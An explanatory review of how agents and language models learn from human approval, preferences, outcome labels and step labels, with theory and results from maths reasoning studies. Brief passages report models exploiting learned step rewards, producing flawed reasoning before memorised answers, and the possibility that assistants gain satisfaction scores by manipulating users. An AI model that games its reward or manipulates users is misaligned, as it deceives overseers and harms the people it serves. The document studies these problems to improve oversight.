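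It is unclear how far this result extends beyond a small maze. VI-TAMER had a full map and updated every cell 40 times per move, which is impossible in most realistic tasks. Knox and Stone also tried a version that mainly updated cells near the agent, as many practical algorithms do. It took 272 moves on average to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the full version. They suspect that generosity was again the cause, because familiar cells had accumulated positive values while unexplored ones were still at zero. They therefore recommended myopic learning for practical use and left planning for further research.

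### Approval that depends on what the learner already does

TAMER also assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same score throughout training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking on forbidden cells. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes it crossed the forbidden cells (bad), took a detour (alright) or took the best permitted route (good). In the third episode every dog took the detour. Participants rated the dog's first step in that episode on a scale from −50 to 50, and the average was 9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good. On average, people approved of the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour.

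MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a trainer's approval of an action resembles that action's advantage over the learner's current policy. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's score directly as the weight $w_t$ in the general policy update introduced earlier.

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points in the long run. If the agent almost always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 5 and deserves approval. Once the agent almost always takes the best one, the middle action has an advantage of about −5 and deserves disapproval. The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent takes it more often, so the trainer can gradually stop rewarding it. Animal trainers use the same strategies.

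The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the exact formula. When a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, it is following its usual policy, so the advantage is zero, yet participants gave that step a clearly negative score. They seem to have compared the step with the best route as well as with the dog's past behaviour.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes TAMER's score as the value of an action if the agent then follows the policy the trainer has in mind. COACH's score depends on what the agent would do next under its current policy. If a diabetes drug needs regular blood tests, a TAMER trainer should approve it as long as it works well with monitoring, while a COACH trainer should disapprove until the agent has learned to order the tests. Unlike a TAMER trainer,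 a COACH trainer therefore needs an up-to-date idea of the agent's policy, which people can only estimate by watching the agent, but can keep raising the standard as the agent improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours, each in under two minutes, to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. TAMER learned three of them and failed on the two that combined simpler skills. It also tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later rewarded it once for the same thing. TAMER treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any positive score makes an action more likely. The comparison is informal, since the only trainer was one of COACH's designers.

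COACH has its own problems when the trainer's scores measure something other than the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered trainers who score the immediate reward, the advantage, or whether an action matches a target policy. They showed that the original algorithm can settle on a worse policy because it ignores the discount factor, and proved that a modified version converges under all three schemes if the trainer applies one consistently.

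Another approach, policy shaping, treats approval as uncertain evidence that an action is correct. In the Advise algorithm, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the designer estimates the probability $C$ that any one of the trainer's labels is right. If $\Delta$ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in some state, then

$$P(\text{action is good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

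With $C = 0.8$, one net approval gives a probability of 80%, and three give 98.5%. The agent multiplies this probability by its own probability of choosing the action, based on what it has learned from the environment, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula allows for occasional mistakes but treats every label as independent evidence, so a trainer who misunderstands the situation and approves the same bad action three times also produces 98.5%.

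| Method | What a score means | What the trainer must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | The action's long-term worth if good decisions follow | Later effects of each action | Changing standards can erase earlier lessons |
| VI-TAMER | A reward to add up over time | Which states or actions deserve reward, without creating loops | Positive circuits |
| COACH | Improvement on the current policy | Later effects, and how the agent behaves now | Depends on the trainer's estimate of the policy |
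| Advise | Evidence that the action is correct | Whether the action is correct | Repeats of one mistake look like strong evidence |

Changing standards remain a problem in recent work. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used real-time scores from 50 people who had each watched agents play three visual games for five or ten minutes per game. Similar behaviour often received very different scores at different times, which the researchers attribute to rising expectations. To address this, they compared scores only within windows of about five seconds, turning each group of ten scores into 45 pairwise preferences and counting small differences as ties. They then combined reward models from different people by voting, though this would not correct a mistake that most of the people shared. The resulting agents did better than agents trained on the raw scores, and in the more complex games they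 also beat agents trained on a detailed, expert-written reward function.

### How an agent can outperform its trainer

A myopic agent can play better than the person who trained it, because judging a performance is often easier than giving one. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep neural network so that it could learn an Atari bowling game from images. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for fifteen. Six of the agents outscored their trainers, and the other three matched them. On average, the agents overtook the trainers after seven minutes, and by the end they had passed a professional game tester.

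The trainers only had to recognise the agent's good throws; they didn't need to aim the ball or time its spin well themselves. The agent could then repeat a good throw more reliably than a person could. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach who helps athletes improve without being able to match them. In Tetris, by contrast, the trainers had no more useful feedback to give after a few games.

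However, the bowling trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, usually two to four seconds after the decision that mattered. Their feedback was therefore attached to actions but based on hindsight rather than on predictions of which throws would work. Warnell and colleagues found that agents learned better when the algorithm spread credit evenly over about four seconds than when it concentrated credit on the most recent second, although only eight or nine people tested each version. The study shows that people can train an agent to surpass them when an action's result appears within seconds, but the diabetes adviser's trainer would have to wait months to see a result.

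### When preferences contain advantages

Many systems learn from preferences between two short clips of behaviour instead of numerical scores. The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. Suppose that every step costs 1 point until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips total −2 points, so the method predicts an even split, although almost everyone would prefer the first.

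Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, assume instead that people compare regret, which is how much each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. In general,

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \text{clip 1}} A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in \text{clip 2}} A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

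where $A^*$ is the advantage of an action compared with the best policy. This is never above zero, and regret is the same quantity with the sign reversed. The model predicts that 98% of people will choose the clip that moves towards the goal. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that regret fits real human preferences better than total reward does.

If people do judge regret, a reward model fitted in the usual way will predict advantages, and an RL algorithm will then add them up as if they were rewards. Knox and colleagues show that this mistake is harmless if the model is perfect. The best action in every state then scores exactly zero and every other action scores less, so the agent can't gain total reward by repeating a loop, and the best policy stays the same. The agent doesn't need to plan, though, because it could just take the highest-scoring action, as TAMER does.

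Errors in learned models reintroduce a version of the positive circuit. Adding 1 to every score leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, so the preference data cannot rule out such a shift. But the shift can give a neutral loop a positive total score, and then an agent that adds up scores will avoid finishing. In 75 of 1,080 runs on small simulated mazes, adding up the scores performed differently from choosing the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the highest-scoring loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better. Including clips that continue after the end of an episode, with zero reward, reduced the error but didn't remove it. The preferences in these tests came from a program that followed the regret model exactly, so real preferences would probably cause further errors.

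Developers of language models have mostly avoided this problem, perhaps by luck. RLHF usually treats each complete reply as one action and ignores its effect on later turns of the conversation, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the reward model's scores are rewards, but makes sense if they are advantages. A rater who prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer may already be considering how the conversation will go. Adding up these scores over a long conversation could create an incentive to prolong it or cut it short.

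Researchers are still looking for a model of preferences that fits what overseers know. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains language models on the assumption that preferences express regret. The regret model assumes that evaluators know or can estimate each action's advantage, which may require a detailed understanding of how the environment works, so *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise.

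In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried changing how people give preferences to fit a model, rather than changing the model to fit people. Showing people the calculated reward or regret of each clip brought their choices close to the chosen model, but this requires the true reward function, which developers normally don't know. Training people to use a particular model also worked, while rewording the question helped only in some cases. In a follow-up, trained participants no longer followed a model when asked to apply it to a new task, possibly because they were tired.

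## Is outcome feedback harder to learn from when every label is right?

Outcome feedback never carries more information than a correct score for every step, and learning from outcomes alone can require anything from somewhat more data to an impossible amount. The increase is modest if a trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards and the data cover the situations a good policy would reach. If only a flawless trajectory earns any reward, the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

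The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to a result. Suppose that a diabetes adviser makes two decisions, first choosing drug A or B and then a high or low dose, and that a clinic records only a total score for the year:

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Drug B** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Nobody scored the drug or the dose separately, but drug A beats drug B by 0.4 at either dose, and the high dose beats the low one by 0.3 with either drug. If the rewards add up, three of the totals would have been enough, because the fourth has to be 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.2. The totals don't fully determine the reward for each step, since drug A and the high dose could be worth 0.5 and 0.4 or 0.6 and 0.3, but the best choices are the same either way. With 20 such decisions there are 1,048,576 possible paths, but 21 noise-free totals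 would be enough to find the better option at every step. These are the totals for a starting path and for each of the 20 paths that differ from it in one decision.

Now suppose the 20 decisions earn 1 point if all of them are right and 0 otherwise. Only one path in 1,048,576 earns the point, and a path with 19 right decisions gets 0, the same as a path with none. A learner that tries the paths in random order needs about 524,000 attempts on average. With a correct label on every step, it needs only one attempt, because it can then keep the right choices and switch the wrong ones.

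### Why totals can be nearly as good as step rewards

Jia and colleagues proved that totals are enough in a fairly general setting. The learner receives a fixed set of trajectories, each with its total. It fits a reward model whose predicted step rewards add up to the recorded totals, then passes those predictions to any ordinary method that expects step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy $\pi$,

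$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average total, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average the reward model predicts. $H$ is the horizon (the number of steps), $n$ is the number of trajectories, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant.

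The remaining term, $C(\pi)$, measures coverage, which is how well the data represent what the policy would do:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{\text{chance that } \pi \text{ reaches state } s \text{ and takes action } a \text{ at step } h}{\text{chance of the same in the data}}$$

If a policy would prescribe a second drug to patients with kidney disease in 10% of cases at the sixth visit, and this happens in 1% of the data, the ratio is 10. $C(\pi)$ is the largest such ratio. If the data never include something the policy would do, $C(\pi)$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

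For the same coverage and accuracy, doubling the number of steps requires at most about eight times as many trajectories, so the number required grows at most polynomially with the horizon. In the task that rewards only a flawless path, going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the number of paths by about a million.

The data only have to cover individual steps. Suppose past advisers chose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, and their choices didn't affect which states came later. The best option at each step appears in half of the trajectories, so $C = 2$, even though the best complete path appears in only about one in a million trajectories.

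In the drug example, a reward model that matches the totals can still overrate one step and underrate another, but the errors cancel on every path and do no harm. Suppose it overrates drug A by 0.1. To match the totals for drug A, it must underrate both doses by 0.1, and to match the totals for drug B, it must then overrate drug B by 0.1 too. The proof extends this idea to longer tasks. If the data often pass through some state, they combine many ways of reaching it with many ways of continuing, so errors that varied among them would show up in the totals.

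This argument works only if different histories can lead to the same state. For a language model, the state is usually the whole text so far, so texts that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the states then means covering whole trajectories, which can be exponentially harder. The theorem is therefore weaker support for outcome supervision of language models than it first appears.

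Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more precisely how much extra data outcome feedback requires. If each of $H$ steps is worth up to 1 point, a learner with good coverage needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ points of the best policy, and no method can do better in general. The known minimum with step rewards is on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Learning from totals alone therefore takes more data by a factor of $H$, or roughly 20 times as much for 20 steps. Their hardest case has no random transitions and only two actions, so the need for extra data comes from compressing $H$ rewards into one number.

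### When outcomes reveal too little

Ren and Xie also studied the task that pays only if every step is right. They proved that for any method trained on $n$ outcomes, there is a version of the task in which its expected score falls short of the best by at least

$$\frac14\left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right)$$

With 20 steps and 100,000 trajectories, the shortfall is at least 0.20 out of a possible 1. Reducing it below 0.125 takes more than 262,000 trajectories. Changing one step affects the outcome only if all the other steps are right, whereas with additive rewards it would change the total regardless of the other steps. This makes learning hard even though coverage is good ($C$ is at most 2). The task is much easier if the data come from a policy that is already competent. For example, a policy that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, completes 12% of its trajectories without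 a mistake.

A verdict of "good" or "bad" on a whole trajectory can also obscure its total reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), the learner receives a label for each of $m$ equal segments of a trajectory. If each label is the sum of the segment's rewards, dividing the trajectory into more segments hardly speeds up learning. If each label is a yes-or-no verdict whose probability depends on that sum through the S-shaped curve $\sigma$, the bounds on the learner's losses contain the factor $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest step reward. With 24 steps worth up to 1 point each, this factor is about 163,000 for one verdict per trajectory and about 20 for four.

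This is because the curve is almost flat at high totals. A trajectory worth 10 points and one worth 12 would both be rated good more than 99.99% of the time, so the labels barely distinguish them. Simulations in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) showed the same contrast between sums and verdicts. With verdicts, learning was generally slower when the segments were uneven, especially if one was very long.

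Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, turned to agents that collect their own data. The cost is again polynomial if some single distribution of states and actions covers everything the agent's possible policies might do. But the simple recipe of fitting step rewards first and then acting on them can fail. In one of their examples, the second of two steps offers a choice between option 1, which brings the total to 0.40, and option 2, which brings it to 0.39. The agent considers two reward models:

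| | First step | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True model** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| **False model** | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both models correctly predict a total of 0.39 for option 2. An agent that has tried only option 2 and adopts the false model expects 0.38 from option 1, so it never tries option 1 and never discovers the mistake. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the value estimates together, and favouring optimistic combinations that fit the data.

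They also constructed a two-step problem in which outcomes are exponentially worse than step rewards. The agent picks one of many directions in a $d$-dimensional space, one of which is a hidden target. If $x$ measures how closely the chosen direction matches the target, the average rewards are

$$r_1 = \frac{1+x}{3} + \text{bonus}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{1-x}{3}$$

where only the target earns the bonus. The first reward works like the hints in a game of hot and cold, and because it changes smoothly with direction, the agent can find the target in a number of episodes that grows roughly with $d^2$. In the total, $x$ cancels out. Every direction scores an average of 0.67 except the target, which scores 0.78, so the agent has to try them one by one. With $d = 100$, the construction allows more than 600 million directions. This doesn't contradict the polynomial result, since no single distribution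 can cover that many directions well.

Depth can cause a similar loss of information. *The Critical Horizon* considers tasks in which each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how much a good and a bad version of step $t$ differ in the states they lead to immediately, and let $\eta$ be the largest share of that difference that can survive each further step. Telling the two versions apart from outcomes then requires at least about

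$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

trajectories. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, a million outcomes cannot reliably evaluate a step more than about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is about 32 steps. Collecting more data helps little, since doubling it at $\eta = 0.9$ extends the limit by fewer than seven steps. An occasional step label helps more, because it restarts the decay. If every step blurs the signal equally, the best plan is to space these labels evenly.

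The bound is less worrying when the only goal is a good outcome. Suppose that a solution is either on track or off track, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it. Then $\eta = (1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$, and evaluating a step 50 steps before the end takes about 38,000 times as many outcomes as evaluating the last one. But being on track at that early point raises the chance of success by only about half a percentage point, so a mistake there does little harm. It could do much more harm if the later steps became more reliable, because its effect would be more likely to last to the end, or if every step had to be sound, as in a proof.

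Correct outcome labels can also give little information about a solution's steps because the outcome is only loosely linked to whether the steps are correct. In the face-mask problem, for example, a solution with a faulty step reached the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that write out their thoughts about a solution before predicting whether it succeeded. Accurate predictions guarantee that those thoughts contain information about individual steps only if the steps' correctness largely determines the result and the model can't guess the result by a shortcut.

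These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how steps combine and what the data cover:

| Score of a trajectory | Coverage | Extra cost of having only outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step rewards | Good for every state and action | About one factor of the horizon |
| 1 if every step is right, otherwise 0 | Good for every state and action | Exponential in the horizon |
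| Sum of two step rewards with a simple structure | Too many states to cover | Exponential in the number of dimensions |
| Depends on the final state, with a blurred signal | Worsens exponentially with depth | Exponential in the distance from the end |

### When step rewards lead to the best outcome

Rewarding each step makes learning easier, but maximising those rewards doesn't always produce the best result. *The Critical Horizon* gives the example of a 100-step process that gets each step right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but all 100 are right only 37% of the time. Suppose another method gets all 100 right half the time and 90 right the other half. It averages only 95, so a learner that maximises the number of correct steps would reject it, although it gets all 100 right more often.

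Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition for avoiding this conflict. For each history $h$, let $A_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the set of actions that allow the best expected outcome, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. Let $A_{\text{step}}(h)$ be the set that allows the highest expected total of step rewards. Every policy that maximises step rewards also maximises the outcome if and only if

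$$A_{\text{step}}(h) \subseteq A_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{at every history } h$$

This ordering condition concerns only which actions rank highest, so the step rewards don't have to match the outcome in size and can even be somewhat wrong. If the best action's expected outcome is at least 0.10 higher than that of every worse action, the condition holds as long as every value calculated from the step rewards is less than 0.05 from the true one.

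Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a task in which an agent can consult tools, at a penalty, before naming a hidden target. Small transformer models trained on the outcome behaved most like the optimal policy. Models rewarded for the immediate progress from each query behaved most like a short-sighted policy that values a query only by how much it improves the next answer. The researchers then gave each query more credit for later progress by raising a discount factor from 0 to 1. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the models became more like the optimal policy than the short-sighted one, and between 0.90 and 0.95, violations of the condition disappeared, so the fault lay in step scores that ignored later effects. A small pretrained language model showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and immediate rewards.

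One way to meet the condition is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state that usually expresses how promising it looks, and adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is a rough estimate of the chance that a patient's diabetes will be under control at the end of the year. A step that raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.1 to the reward, and a step that lowers it back to 0.6 subtracts 0.1. If $\Phi$ is zero after the last step, these additions sum to $-\Phi(s_1)$ over a whole trajectory, which no action can change. The best policy therefore stays the same even if the estimate is poor, though a poor estimate may not speed up learning.

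Shaping also prevents the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found in human approval, because an agent gains nothing by stepping away from the goal and back. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of hand-designed rewards to additions without this form. They proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

However, shaping cannot replace the outcome reward. Without $r_t$, every trajectory from the same starting state would have the same total, so maximising the total would not favour any of them. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages can also serve as step rewards without changing the best policy, but learners usually have to estimate advantages from outcomes.

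The theorems on learning from outcomes cover noisy labels that are right on average. They therefore measure how much harder sparse feedback makes learning, but not the effect of an overseer's consistent errors, which more data cannot correct.

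## What did step-by-step labels add in mathematics?

Step labels made mathematical reasoning sounder, and large numbers of them also helped reward models pick out more correct answers. But the people who made the labels could look up the answer, so these experiments are weak evidence about overseers who cannot. Since 2025, developers have relied mainly on answers that a program can check, because models in training learn to exploit the scores that reward models give to steps. Proof checkers can also verify every step of a formal proof without an expert reader.

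### Similar answers, sounder reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of process-based and outcome-based feedback on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with worked solutions. In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate the dataset's worked solutions. At test time it wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

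To train the process-supervised reward model (PRM), annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. Because this was so little data, the researchers started the PRM from the parameters of the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), so the PRM had already learned from final answers.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
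|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| RL against the ORM, without imitation | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then RL against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

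Without a reward model, process-based and outcome-based training led to almost the same share of wrong final answers, although outcome-based training needed only the final number for each problem instead of a full solution. They differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions that reached the right answer, the lowest share with a faulty step was 12.4% after training on final answers, compared with 3.8% after imitation and RL against the process reward model (PRM).

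These rates are rough because each comes from only 200 solutions and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a solution counts as faulty only when both raters object, and rises to 22.8% if one objection is enough. The 3.8% likewise ranges from 0.5% to 7.1%.

The ORM judged steps better than its training would suggest. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Part of this gap is expected, because if a solution goes wrong at its fourth step, outcome labels mark the first three steps "incorrect" too, and a model that reads only those three cannot predict the mistake. However, the pattern also held at the last step, where the two labels differ only if faulty reasoning has led to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the ORM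 than working out the answer.

An overseer who can check only answers may therefore get some supervision of the steps without labeling them. Training the outcome-based model against the ORM instead of the answer key cut the share of right answers with a faulty step from 12.4% to 5.5%. But this may depend on the dataset, because a wrong step in a word problem rarely leads to the right number. Manipulating users, by contrast, raises an assistant's satisfaction scores, so an ORM trained on those scores could learn to give manipulation high scores.

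### What 800,000 labels changed

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH dataset) and about 80 times as many step labels. They tested each reward model by best-of-N selection, in which GPT-4 writes N solutions, the reward model picks one, and a program checks its final answer. They did not train GPT-4 to earn higher scores from the reward models.

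The labellers read solutions one step at a time and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step was correct and made progress, a neutral one was acceptable but made no progress, and anything else was negative. For most of the dataset, they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, labellers had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

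Obvious mistakes would have taught the PRM little, so the researchers mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. They retrained the PRM after each of ten rounds. In a smaller experiment with simulated labels, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

The PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score of a solution is the product of these estimates:

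$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

A solution's score is the product of its step scores. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 give 0.27, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower the score. Multiplying also slightly favours short solutions.

The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the PRM as the number of solutions increased. The PRM still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one per colour, and the PRM accepted this. There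 are ten, because Bob can return either of the two balls of the colour Alice moved.

These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM had over ten times as many, chosen at random, while the PRM had solutions chosen to fool it. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM as a synthetic labeller in place of people. They labelled the same solutions in three ways:

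- The large PRM marked each step up to the first mistake.
- The large PRM gave one verdict on the whole solution, "correct" only if it accepted every step.
- A program compared the final answer with the key.

Step labels produced the best reward models at every dataset size. Using the large process reward model (PRM) to judge whole solutions worked noticeably better than checking only their final answers, probably because the PRM rejected solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

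This experiment separates the effect of how detailed feedback is from the effect of where it comes from. The first two methods use the same judge and differ only in how detailed the labels are, so the difference in their results shows that knowing where a solution went wrong helps. The last two both give one label per solution, so the difference in their results shows that judging the reasoning instead of checking the answer against a key also helps. One limitation is that the judge was a model, which applied a more consistent standard than human labellers would.

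Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers. In the controlled comparison, a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels gave similar results, and step labels gave better results when both were plentiful. Step labels take far more work here because a program can check the answers with almost no effort. Without an answer key, the difference in work would be small, since a person judging whether a solution is sound must look for its first mistake anyway.

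### Labels made with the answer at hand

In both Uesato and colleagues' study and the PRM800K project, annotators knew the correct final answer when they judged the steps. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a full reference solution. The PRM800K researchers did not, because they feared it would bias annotators towards one method. They did provide the final answer, which could help annotators notice their own misunderstandings.

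The correct answer also influenced which solutions labellers saw. In the main phase of PRM800K, only 13.2% of the solutions reached it. A labeller who sees a wrong final answer knows there is a mistake and only has to find it, while an overseer without the correct answer must first decide whether there is one.

Uesato and colleagues' figures on agreement suggest that this is much harder. On the training solutions, many of which had wrong answers, annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. On test solutions with right answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound. The second figure is worse than it looks, because most of these solutions were sound. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

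$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

It was 0.915 for the training solutions but 0.34 for the test solutions, which implies that raters guessing at the same rates would have agreed about 80% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the two tasks differed and the researchers had used the same training solutions to screen out unreliable annotators. Still, people often disagreed about the steps when the final answer didn't indicate a mistake, even in grade-school mathematics with a reference solution provided.

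Neither project measured how accurate step labels would be without the answer. A partial solution is to train a PRM on problems with known answers and use it on problems without them, since it needs no answer once trained. Lightman and colleagues tested theirs on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams. Given 100 solutions per question, the PRM picked a right answer for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. On the 60 chemistry questions, the PRM scored 80.0%, the ORM 68.9% and majority voting 71.7%. However, a sound step in these exams looks much like a sound step in MATH, and OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

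### How wrong reasoning reaches right answers

Grading by answer key rewards any solution that ends correctly, including one that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in its classification of such flaws. The 4-billion-parameter model it studied, trained on final answers, often divided by a quantity without checking that it was not zero, assumed that a triangle was equilateral when the problem didn't say so, or tested a rule on a few numbers and concluded that it always held. In what the paper calls miracle steps, the correct result appeared abruptly after an argument that did not lead to it.

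Memorisation probably explains many of the miracle steps. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems where it had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its solution had another kind of flaw. If the model can recall an answer from its original training data, outcome feedback rewards it for writing any plausible-looking argument before that answer.

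Estimates of how often right answers come from flawed reasoning depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and classed the reasoning behind 44% to 63% of their right answers on GSM8K as flawed, far more than Uesato and colleagues found. Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 had flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These questions were unusually likely to expose the problem, so the rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

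According to *FAPO* (2025), flawed solutions speed up learning early in training, when a model can rarely produce a fully correct solution, but may hold the model back later by reinforcing unreliable reasoning.

Mang and colleagues tried to remove miracle steps by training with a reward model that graded each whole solution against a rubric for that problem. On AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, the model trained with outcome rewards solved 26.7% of problems with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training with rubrics raised this to 62.6% and made miracle steps 71% less common. A single grade for the whole solution was therefore enough for a large improvement, as long as it depended on the reasoning. But writing a rubric for a problem requires a person or model that knows what a sound solution needs.

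### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model without any step labels. For R1-Zero, the first version, the reward came from simple rules. A program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran code against tests, and a smaller check made sure that the reasoning appeared in the right format. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and each solution's advantage depended on how its reward compared with the rest of the group:

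$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and the format rewards are equal, each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every word in a solution gets the same advantage, even the words in faulty steps. Despite this crude signal, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

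DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the development of several AI projects, gives the reasons DeepSeek reported. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. A learned step reward also led to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model to keep up made the process more complicated.

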